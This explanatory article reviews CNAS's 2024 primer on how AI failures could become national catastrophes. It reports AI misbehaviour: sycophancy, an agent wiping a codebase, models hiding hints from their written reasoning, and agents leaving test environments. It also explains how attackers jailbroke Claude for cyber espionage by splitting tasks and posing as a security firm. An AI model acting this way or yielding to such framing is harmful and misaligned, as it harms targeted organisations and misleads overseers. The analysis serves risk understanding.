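# The Center for a New American Security's 2024 taxonomy of how AI failures could become national-security catastrophes

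## What the primer is and what it counts as a catastrophe

*Catalyzing Crisis* is a primer on how failures of artificial intelligence (AI) could become catastrophes for a whole nation. Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a bipartisan think tank in Washington that works on defense and national security, and CNAS published it on June 11, 2024. The primer is about 42 pages long and centers on a taxonomy that sorts 22 issues into four "dimensions of AI safety": new capabilities, technical safety challenges, the integration of AI into complex systems, and the conditions under which companies and governments develop the technology.

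Both authors came to AI from policy. Drexel was then a fellow at CNAS who worked on competition between the United States and China, and had earlier worked on humanitarian technology at the United Nations' migration agency. Withers was a research assistant who had been a policy analyst for several New Zealand government departments. For the primer, they distilled other people's research from a range of fields and ran no experiments of their own. In the acknowledgments, they credit the support of Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy recommended $5,149,398 over three years for CNAS's work on AI policy and governance in general, under its program on potential risks from advanced AI.

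The primer's intended readers were national-security officials. Five weeks after publication, CNAS held a panel, *AI Catastrophic Risks and National Security* (2024), with speakers from the State Department, the staff of the House Committee on Homeland Security, and the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction. The primer and panel were part of CNAS's AI Safety and Stability project, since renamed *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*. The project's agenda now includes future misalignment and loss of control in AI agents, as well as cyber operations, biological weapons, nuclear stability and finance.

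### The gap between bias and extinction

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached 100 million users within two months. As it spread, the public grew more alarmed about harms ranging from biased decisions and lost jobs to new biological weapons and human extinction. By late 2023, companies and governments had begun to act. OpenAI set up a Preparedness team to study catastrophic risks, and Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to a model's potential for catastrophe. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October. In November, 28 countries signed a declaration at the British government's Bletchley Park summit that AI could do "catastrophic" harm.

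The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order soon after taking office, as The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) recounts. The Bletchley summit had more lasting results, including the International AI Safety Report. The report's second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers much of the same ground as the primer.

Drexel and Withers argue that policymakers were overlooking AI catastrophes that would fall far short of extinction but still cripple the United States, such as a bioterrorist attack that AI made easier, a nationwide financial meltdown or an unintended nuclear exchange. They thought debate focused instead on harms that AI already does, such as discrimination, and on whether some future AI might end the human species. They consider the overlooked events less speculative than extinction because the capabilities that could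 enable them are closer to hand. They also consider them familiar, since the US government already ranks nuclear escalation, biological attack and financial collapse among its priorities.

An earlier CNAS commentary made a similar argument. *To Avoid AI Catastrophes, We Must Think Smaller*, published in the news outlet The Messenger in September 2023, criticized talk of regulation for drifting toward long-term, theoretical dangers. Its example of a more immediate danger was MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that researchers had used to generate designs for thousands of chemical weapons within hours.

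The leading AI companies and 28 governments already recognized catastrophic risk as a category before the primer appeared. The Preparedness team, the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Bletchley Declaration all addressed catastrophe, and Drexel and Withers cite all three. The primer's complaint about a gap is stronger for public debate, where people used "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. That debate has not changed much. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* still weighed extinction against more urgent present harms and recommended that scarce resources go to those harms first.

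Drexel and Withers based the 2024 primer partly on the judgment that AI systems had not yet significantly changed the catastrophic risk in any single domain, at least not obviously. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. This does not prove that the risk has changed, but it is much less reassuring than the primer's judgment.

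### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Researchers on AI risk often sort harms by who, if anyone, intended them. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write convincing messages that claim to be from a victim's bank. An accident is unintended harm caused by a system's error or by how people and machines work together. For example, a coding agent may wipe the codebase of a project it was assigned to, one of the everyday failures that Jackson (2026) uses to argue for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. Misalignment occurs when a system learns to pursue an objective other than the one its developers or operators intended.

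Understanding misalignment requires knowing roughly where an AI system's behavior comes from. A neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and most other current AI, turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, and its behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than programmers, sets those numbers by adjusting them little by little until the network scores well on examples or feedback. Developers choose what to reward, but they have to find out afterward what behavior the training produced.

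OpenAI had such a surprise after it updated the model behind ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that the update had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. The training favored an assistant that pleased users in the moment, although OpenAI wanted one that served them well.

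Other researchers classify AI harms differently. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at the AI company Google DeepMind use "misalignment" only for cases in which the system knows that its developer did not intend the harm. They call harm that the system did not foresee a mistake. Their very broad notion of knowing includes biases that training has made instinctive, so it could probably cover the ChatGPT case too. They also warn that the categories overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a human criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers. Drexel and Withers do not sort by intent, and their scheme includes alignment as part of one entry among the technical failures.

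### The scale of crises

Drexel and Withers separate catastrophic from existential risk by placing crises on a spectrum based on states' ability to respond. An emergency triggers local crisis management, and a disaster triggers regional crisis management. A catastrophe requires the highest levels of state response. Its effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged, and it causes large-scale loss of life or economic vitality. An existential event would overwhelm every state's ability to respond and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization.

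Sociologists of disaster had made similar distinctions long before. E. L. Quarantelli, founding director of the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center, set out the lower three steps in *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena* (2000). *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, Quarantelli's essay for the Social Science Research Council, applied them to Hurricane Katrina. In Quarantelli's account, a catastrophe leaves a community unable to cope. It damages most buildings, including the bases of the emergency services, it prevents local officials from doing their jobs, and it hits neighboring towns so hard that they cannot send help.

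The death toll matters less on this view than one might expect. Quarantelli classes Hurricane Hugo's impact on the Caribbean island of St. Croix in 1989 as a catastrophe and the 1985 Mexico City earthquake as a major disaster, although far more people died in Mexico City. Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90 percent of the homes on St. Croix. The earthquake killed thousands of people but destroyed less than two percent of the housing, and those who lost their homes could move in with relatives across town.

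Drexel and Withers apply much the same thought to whole nations, and three earthquakes of 2010 show how it works out.

| Earthquake | Magnitude | Deaths | Place on the primer's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, January | 7.0 | 100,000 or more | Catastrophe |
| Chile, February | 8.8 | 525 | Disaster, arguably catastrophe |
| Canterbury, New Zealand, September | 7.1 | 2 | Emergency or disaster |

Haiti meets every part of the definition. The earthquake did about $8 billion of damage, roughly a year's output of the Haitian economy, and it hit the government too, badly damaging the National Palace and much of the capital. New Zealand had an earthquake of almost the same magnitude eight months later and coped. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Haiti, because New Zealand's earthquake struck before dawn near a small town, while Haiti's struck in the late afternoon close to a crowded capital.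 Chile's case is less clear. Its earthquake released about 500 times as much energy as Haiti's but killed a tiny fraction as many people. Yet the authorities botched the tsunami warning, and the president declared what Chilean law calls a state of catastrophe. Whether it was a catastrophe in the primer's sense depends on whether 525 deaths and heavy economic damage are "large-scale", and Drexel and Withers don't put a number on the term.

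The scale is relative for financial losses too. *Updating Mental Models of Risk* (Schoonover, Aldrich and Hoyer, 2025) reports that Hurricane Helene killed more than two hundred people and did over $100 billion of damage in 2024, and that the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 cost an estimated $200 billion or more. The fires alone cost more than twenty times as much as the Haitian earthquake, but less than one percent of what the American economy produces in a year. The federal government kept functioning, though its disaster-response resources were badly stretched. Both events therefore look like disasters on the primer's scale, whereas the Haitian earthquake was a catastrophe.

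### What the criterion gains and costs

A scale that depends on the state's ability to respond puts several things into a single measure. Most of the people who died in Haiti died within minutes, under buildings of stone and concrete that could not stand the shaking. No response, however good, would have reached them in time. What killed them was vulnerability, which is a different thing from the size of the shock and from the quality of the rescue. Security analysts have a formula that keeps such factors apart, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* applies it to AI:

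Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

In the formula, threat means the actors, intentions and capabilities that open a path to harm, vulnerability means weaknesses in systems and institutions, and consequence means the harm that results. An analyst can use the formula to identify which factor AI has changed, which isn't possible from knowing only that an event meets the primer's definition of a catastrophe.

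The word "mismanaged" causes more trouble than "unmanageable" because it makes the classification depend on the government's conduct as well as its capacity. Hurricane Katrina killed well over a thousand people in 2005, in a country with ample means to respond. Quarantelli attributed part of the failure to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's position as a weak subordinate of the Department of Homeland Security, which the expertise in its lower ranks could not make up for. A better-organized government might have kept the storm to a disaster rather than a catastrophe. Conversely, if an AI-assisted pathogen killed many thousands of people but a health service contained it competently from the first day, the outbreak would not strictly be a catastrophe, because it was never unmanageable or mismanaged. Two analysts could agree on the deaths and financial losses and still classify the event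 differently because they disagreed about the government's conduct. Classifying an event in advance would also require forecasting how officials will behave.

The primer's scale also has no separate term for a worldwide catastrophe that falls short of ending civilization. The COVID-19 pandemic, with more than seven million reported deaths, called for the highest level of response in almost every country at once but came nowhere near ending civilization. Drexel and Withers can describe it only as many national catastrophes happening together. Other writers keep a separate term for such events. Congress passed a Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, and the RAND assessment that followed from it, by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), uses "global catastrophic risk" for incidents that would seriously harm human civilization or set it back worldwide. A financial collapse confined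 to the United States would be a catastrophe under Drexel and Withers's definition but would not meet RAND's. Crisis managers may not recognize the scale's lower levels, which is awkward for a primer that asks everyone to use terms more precisely. A practitioner writing in the Belfer Center's *Navigating Poly-crisis* treats "emergencies", "disasters" and "crises" as broadly interchangeable.

A numerical definition would avoid most of these problems. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a rough one, which gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. But Drexel and Withers are writing for people whose job is to respond to crises, and a definition based on response makes clear why the subject concerns them. It also covers a kind of harm that a death toll would miss. AI tools can help start a crisis, but they can also weaken a state's ability to cope with one, for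 instance by filling public channels with false information while officials are trying to give instructions. Under this definition, anything that weakens the response raises the risk of catastrophe, even if the original hazard stays the same.

Under Drexel and Withers' definition, a lack of preparation for crises is also part of the catastrophic risk. The Progressive complained in April 2026 of such a lack in American AI policies, which it said provide for ongoing oversight but contain no emergency institutions or protocols. The definition also lets Drexel and Withers compare countries by how well they have handled crises, as they later do with China. They can do this without resolving the debate over extinction, though much of the worry about misalignment has concerned that most severe outcome.

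### Four dimensions and 22 issues

Drexel and Withers sort the factors that make an AI catastrophe more or less likely into dimensions, with a question for each. They do not try to list the catastrophes AI might cause, because they consider accurate prediction too difficult when so much depends on where people will use the technology.

| Dimension | Question | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities | What dangers come from what AI newly makes possible? | Dangerous capabilities; emergent capabilities; latent capabilities |
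| Technical safety challenges | How can technical failures raise the risk? | Alignment and specification gaming; robustness; adversarial attacks; calibration; interpretability and explainability; loss of control |
| Integrating AI into complex systems | How can adding AI disrupt high-risk systems? | Automation bias; the lumberjack effect; operator trust; deskilling and enfeeblement; eroded sensitivity to operations; emergent behavior; tight coupling; release and proliferation |
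| Conditions of AI development | How do the circumstances of development affect safety? | Corporate and geopolitical competitive pressures; deficient safety cultures; systemic underinvestment in technical safety research and development; social resilience; engineering memory life cycles |

Much of the primer's vocabulary predates the present worry about AI. Automation bias is people's readiness to accept a machine's answer over their own judgment. The lumberjack effect is the finding that the more of a job automation does, the worse pilots and other operators cope when it fails (the bigger the tree, the harder it falls). Tight coupling means that a system's parts are so closely linked that a failure in one spreads before anyone can step in. Engineering memory life cycles are the periods in which a profession learns from a failure and then forgets it as the engineers who remember it retire.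 Other terms come from statistics and machine learning, such as calibration, which is the match between a system's confidence and how often it is right.

Drexel and Withers describe the four dimensions as shaping risk, and they expect the issues to do most damage in combination. A single event can fall under several rows of the primer's table. Suppose that a trading program behaves badly in a market unlike any in its training data. That is a failure of robustness, which belongs to the second row. It becomes a crash if other firms' programs react within milliseconds, which is an example of tight coupling, from the third row. The firms may also have installed those programs in a hurry because their competitors had, which belongs to the fourth. Bengio and colleagues instead sort risks by the kind of harm, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

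Two of the entries are easy to confuse. "Emergent capabilities", under new capabilities, are unplanned abilities that appear in a model as developers make it larger or train it further. "Emergent behavior", under complex systems, arises when many parts interact, and can arise even when every part works as its makers intended. A laboratory can look for emergent capabilities by testing one model on its own, but to find emergent behavior it would have to run the model together with the markets, networks or military units around it, or observe what happens after others deploy it there.

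## New capabilities: dangerous, emergent and latent

The primer's first dimension covers what AI newly makes possible, even when a system works exactly as intended. A dangerous capability lowers the cost or skill a harmful act requires, as when a chatbot can talk a beginner through a difficult laboratory procedure. Emergent capabilities appear unplanned as developers build larger models. Latent capabilities are present in a model at release, but people discover them only later, through better prompts, added tools or further training. These categories can overlap, because "dangerous" describes what a capability can do, while "emergent" and "latent" describe how people learn of it. A capability that is both dangerous and latent is especially hard for a government to handle, because the public already has the model by the time officials hear what it can do.

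### Dangerous capabilities and the MegaSyn study

A model can be dangerous without being faulty, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. It may help a malicious user by following instructions, and a misaligned model may do no harm. Testers therefore have to assess what a model would enable a particular person to do, as well as whether it behaves as intended.

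The best-known demonstration used MegaSyn, the program that The Messenger's commentary cited. It belonged to Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in Raleigh, North Carolina. MegaSyn proposed new molecules and scored them with models that predicted their effects in the body, rewarding useful activity and penalizing toxicity. In 2020 the company was invited to speak at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons about how someone might misuse such tools. Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, and Sean Ekins, the chief executive, had never considered the question. They answered it by having the program reward predicted toxicity instead.

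In less than six hours, MegaSyn generated 40,000 molecules that scored within the range the researchers had set. These included known chemical warfare agents and many new molecules that the models predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent. The team had used open-source data, a bit of programming and a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The researchers published the result with two colleagues in 2022, and Ekins later presented it to the US National Academies in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

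Urbina and Ekins chose not to narrow the list further, and they neither made nor tested any of the molecules, so it would be a stretch to call the output weapon designs. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, concludes that the study established how easily someone could redirect a drug-design tool and how many candidates the search would then yield, but not that the candidates were toxic.

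To turn the list into a weapon, someone would have to find out which predictions were right, work out how to make the substance, obtain the ingredients, produce enough of it and find a way to use it. In a reply titled *A different shade of grey*, the computational scientist von Csefalvay (2022) argued that no such model could reliably judge whether a compound was feasible or affordable to make. Weapon designers also care about many properties besides toxicity, and existing agents are deadly enough that a state has little reason to want new ones. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programs had repeatedly found theoretical possibilities unworkable in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought the rapid supply of candidates could still speed up the work.

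Fertig may be right about the speed, but the step that MegaSyn made easier had not been holding anyone back. A capability becomes dangerous to the degree that it removes the obstacles that actually stop people. The MegaSyn study did not test for this, but the later experiments in biology did.

### Are emergent capabilities real?

The primer's second issue rests on the idea of emergent abilities, which Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) put in its standard form in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Such models run ChatGPT and its competitors. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of performance against training computation, the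 line stays near the level of random guessing and then turns sharply upward.

Their survey lists dozens of cases. OpenAI's GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. On a benchmark of exam questions from 57 subjects, several families of models did no better than guessing until developers trained versions with roughly thirty to fifty times as much computation.

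GPT-3's developers misjudged what a model would need to beat chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected the design of the network or its training objective, and suggested changing them. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, and it scored above chance, which showed that the problem had been GPT-3's size.

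Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come instead from how researchers score the answers. If a task needs ten correct steps, and a model has probability *p* of getting each one right regardless of how it does on the others, its chance of completing the task is *p*¹⁰.

| Success at each step | Correct steps out of ten, on average | Success at the whole task |
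|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising the success rate at each step of a ten-step task from 80 to 95 percent raises the success rate for the whole task from about 11 to 60 percent. Researchers who record only completed tasks will see the model go from usually failing to usually succeeding, though the underlying skill improved only modestly. Small tests make the change look even more sudden. At 50 percent per step, a model completes the task about once in a thousand attempts, so a test of a hundred attempts will most likely record no successes and make the ability seem absent.

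Schaeffer and colleagues checked this against GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, the sudden jump in performance became a gradual improvement. When they added test questions, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance. They also reviewed the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92 percent appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give full marks or none. Finally, they reproduced the effect in image-recognition networks. The networks had been improving smoothly, but seemed to improve suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for classifying several images correctly in a row.

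Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring without partial credit could disguise gradual progress, but they thought this explanation incomplete because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice questions that have no intermediate steps. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too. When they rescored the answers of Google's LaMDA model by how much probability it had given to each option, the jumps disappeared.

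*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) still found a turning point when it applied the same kind of graded scoring to saved snapshots of models in training. Performance on two large exam benchmarks improved only after the model's average error at predicting text fell below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, objects to the statistic Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. Under that statistic, four models of increasing size that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would not count as showing emergence, despite the 70-point jump at the end.

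Both sides can be partly right, and Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown emergent abilities to be impossible. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a hypothesis that would reconcile the findings. A network may learn many separate skills, each of them abruptly, while its average performance improves smoothly because each skill has little effect on the average. If so, developers can forecast a model's overall error quite well and still not know which abilities it will have. The evidence against sudden jumps is strongest for arithmetic and similar multi-step tasks.

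### What the dispute means for warning time

Much of the practical interest in emergence concerns how much warning testers would get before a model becomes dangerous. If abilities arrive suddenly, a laboratory could test one model, find nothing alarming, and train a dangerous successor a few months later. If the apparent jumps come from how tests are scored, testers can have much more notice, but not if they record only whether the model finished the task. They need to know in advance which steps a harmful task involves, measure each one separately, and run enough trials to distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from zero.

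The mirage argument is also less reassuring than its name suggests, because the danger may jump even if the ability grows smoothly. A criminal who gets nine out of ten steps right usually achieves nothing, so the harm follows the last column of the table, not the first.

The assumption that each step gets only one attempt also matters, because someone who notices a failed step can often repeat it. With one retry at each step, a model that succeeds 80 percent of the time effectively succeeds 96 percent of the time, and its chance of completing ten steps rises from 11 to about 66 percent. That is a bigger gain than raising the success rate at each step from 80 to 95 percent without retries, and it requires only a way to check the work, not a new model.

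Bengio and colleagues conclude in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that researchers cannot yet say whether better methods will make such capabilities easier to forecast. Bettelheim and Owens write in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (2026) that, as a result, biosecurity officials have to design guardrails without knowing how some AI systems will act.

### Latent capabilities

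*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) measured a latent capability in a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already released. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems raised the model's accuracy from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on one set and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on a harder set, without retraining. The model could already solve most of the easier problems, but anyone who had tested it with the plain questions would have concluded that it could not.

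Researchers do not always separate latent capabilities from emergent ones. Bengio and colleagues say models showed emergence when they became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. In the primer's terms, this is at least partly latency, since the change was in the prompt. The two can also depend on each other. Wei and colleagues report that step-by-step prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models of about 100 billion parameters or more. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, showed a similar pattern when the examples were written instructions. It made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks but improved a model of 68 billion. A tester who tried either technique only on a small model would have missed its benefit in a large one.

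Testing before release therefore shows only the minimum a model can do, and millions of users may later discover more. A company that runs its model on its own computers can add safeguards when someone finds a new use for it, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. The primer covers this problem under its third dimension.

### The 2024 judgment and the evidence from biology

The primer judged only that AI had not yet changed the catastrophic risk in any single domain in a direct, significant and obvious way. Newer evidence can still test that judgment in the domains the primer names, and in chemistry it has held up fairly well. MegaSyn is more than four years old, and the objections to treating its list as a step toward a weapon still stand.

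The most careful experiments have been in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial run for Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks modeled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the target. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group was told which protocols or materials to use.

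Four people in the LLM group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The difference is far too small to show that either group did better, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The LLM group's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's to more than two and a half times as high. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLM access made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

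Other results favored the LLM group. Sixty-nine percent of its members succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The LLM group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This pattern closely resembles the upper rows of the ten-step table, where better performance at every step barely changes the number of people who finish. If the analogy holds, later models could make a visible difference quite suddenly.

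Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that one cause of the null result was a problem participants could solve entirely on a computer. In one task, they had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and by what method. The original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had ordered both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on part was therefore perhaps 41 percent, about twice what the original count implied. This weakens the explanation that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the hands-on know-how that is hard to get from text, although both groups did name YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of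 any LLM.

The models in the trial often gave bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better. So although the trial measured mid-2025 models well, its results are a poor guide to models of late 2026.

LLMs already helped novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without LLMs on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did even better alone, so the novices weren't getting the models' best performance. That unused ability is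 a latent capability in a dangerous domain, and users could draw it out just by learning to ask better questions.

Researchers disagree about how much inexperience still protects against biological misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on their own and their colleagues' years of laboratory work to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so nobody should rely on inexperience as a defense. Five novices in the Active Site trial completed the core tasks without AI, which fits this argument. But nearly a third of the LLM group failed to grow cells to the required standard in eight weeks with all the equipment at hand, and someone working in secret would find it harder.

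A trial with novices cannot measure how much a model might help trained scientists. Its advice might take them further, since they already have the skills that the Active Site participants lacked. Two months after the primer, Drexel and Withers complained in a longer CNAS (2024) report on biology that policymakers had historically underrated the danger from the routine work of well-intentioned scientists. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its chatbot Claude for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that no law required Anthropic to block them.

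The 2024 judgment about biology was probably right when Drexel and Withers made it, since even a year later the best models gave beginners no clear advantage in finishing the work. It is no longer a safe assumption. Newer models have stopped making the kind of mistakes that held the 2025 participants back, and the companies already had enough doubt in 2025 to add extra safeguards. No laboratory trial has yet tested the models of late 2026.

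### Cyber operations, finance and nuclear command

In cybersecurity, the evidence comes from an actual attack, which Anthropic described in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's model write software and run commands, against about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

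The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by breaking the operation into innocent-looking tasks and telling Claude it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. Claude then examined the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. At the peak of the attack, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, which is faster than any human team could work.

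Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had extracted, so the attackers had to check its work. Anthropic is the only source for these figures, and it did not publish the technical traces that other security researchers would need to verify them.

Even with those reservations, the primer's judgment has aged worst in this domain. Espionage against thirty organizations is nowhere near a catastrophe in the primer's sense, but a few people ran an operation that would once have needed a skilled team, and labor is a large part of what such operations cost. AI has plainly changed the threat in the formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence. The effect on overall risk depends partly on whether defenders gain as much from the same tools, which *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) examines. CSIS cites a more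 recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face as an early case of strong capabilities combined with loss of control. It is one of several incidents in which AI agents have left their test environments.

The judgment is harder to test for financial meltdown and nuclear escalation. A more capable model does not endanger a market or a missile force until an institution gives it a role there, so the risk depends far more on how institutions use the model than on what it can do in a laboratory. No evidence comparable to the Active Site trial or the 2025 espionage campaign shows that AI has significantly raised either risk, so the 2024 judgment can stand for now in these two domains.

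Taking one domain at a time, however, hides the combined effect of changes across domains. Anthropic's models were among those that helped the novices in the Active Site laboratory, and another Anthropic model carried out most of the espionage campaign, whose targets included financial institutions. Unlike toxicity models such as those in MegaSyn, which serve one field, a general-purpose model can change the risks in several domains with a single release, and modest changes in each could add up to a significant one.

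## Technical failures, including misalignment and loss of control

The primer's second dimension covers technical failures. Misalignment differs from most of the six issues in this dimension because it concerns what a system has learned to do rather than how well it does its job. Withers later discussed this difference in *Off Target* (2026), a CNAS working paper with Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu on what misalignment means for military and intelligence agencies.

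### Robustness, calibration and adversarial attacks

A robust system keeps working when conditions differ from those its makers prepared for. Neural networks often fail at this because training strengthens any pattern that predicts the right answer in the examples, even if it doesn't hold elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of the disease.

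Such a shortcut can be surprisingly accurate. Suppose that 80 percent of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, but only 10 percent of those from another do. A program could ignore the lungs, answer "pneumonia" for every image from the first hospital and "healthy" for every image from the second, and be right on 85 percent of an equal mix. At a third hospital, the shortcut would give it no basis for an answer. Systems with this weakness are poorly suited to war, because conditions change quickly and the enemy has a strong incentive to change them further.

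An AI system is well calibrated when the confidence it reports matches how often it is right. If a system labels 100 objects as enemy targets, each with 90 percent confidence, about 90 of the labels should be right. If only 70 are right, the system is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and an officer who trusted the reported confidence would expect 10 mistakes and get 30.

The gap matters most when someone uses the figure to decide whether to act. If a commander considers a wrong strike five times as bad as a missed target, a strike is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds five in six, or about 83 percent. The reported 90 percent is above that threshold but the true 70 percent is below it, so by the commander's own standard none of the 100 strikes should go ahead. A system that reported 70 percent would make just as many mistakes, but it would be perfectly calibrated,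 and the commander would know not to strike.

In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately chooses an input that makes the system fail. The simplest kind of image classifier shows why this can work so well. It multiplies each pixel value *x* by a learned weight *w* and adds up the results:

Score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The program reports a tank if the score is above zero. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every pixel slightly in whichever direction lowers the score. For an image with 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, weights all of size 0.01, and a shift of 0.01 per pixel, the score falls by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15, though a person would hardly notice the difference. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.04, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel. A program can therefore pass every test against dust and bad weather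 and still fail against an attacker. Modern networks are far more complicated than this sum, but attackers can exploit them in much the same way.

An attack on a language model can consist of ordinary words, as when the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that it was working for a security firm. The CNAS paper points out that a model compromised by an adversary may behave much like a misaligned one, and that many of the same tools detect both. Misalignment, however, can arise in training without an adversary.

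### Explainability and interpretability

Engineers can check conventional software by tracing its rules, but a neural network has no hand-written rules to trace. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the network's learned numbers do. Explainability has the more modest aim of giving users an understandable account of a particular output. A picture showing which parts of the film most affected the pneumonia detector's answer might have been enough to reveal the problem, if it had highlighted a corner instead of the lungs.

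Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read this text, but it is an incomplete record of what produced the answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models hints to the answers of exam questions. The hints frequently changed the models' answers, but the models mentioned them in their written reasoning in only 20 to 30 percent of cases.

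Opacity does no damage by itself. It belongs among the technical failures because it keeps people from finding the others before an accident does.

### The timing error at Dhahran

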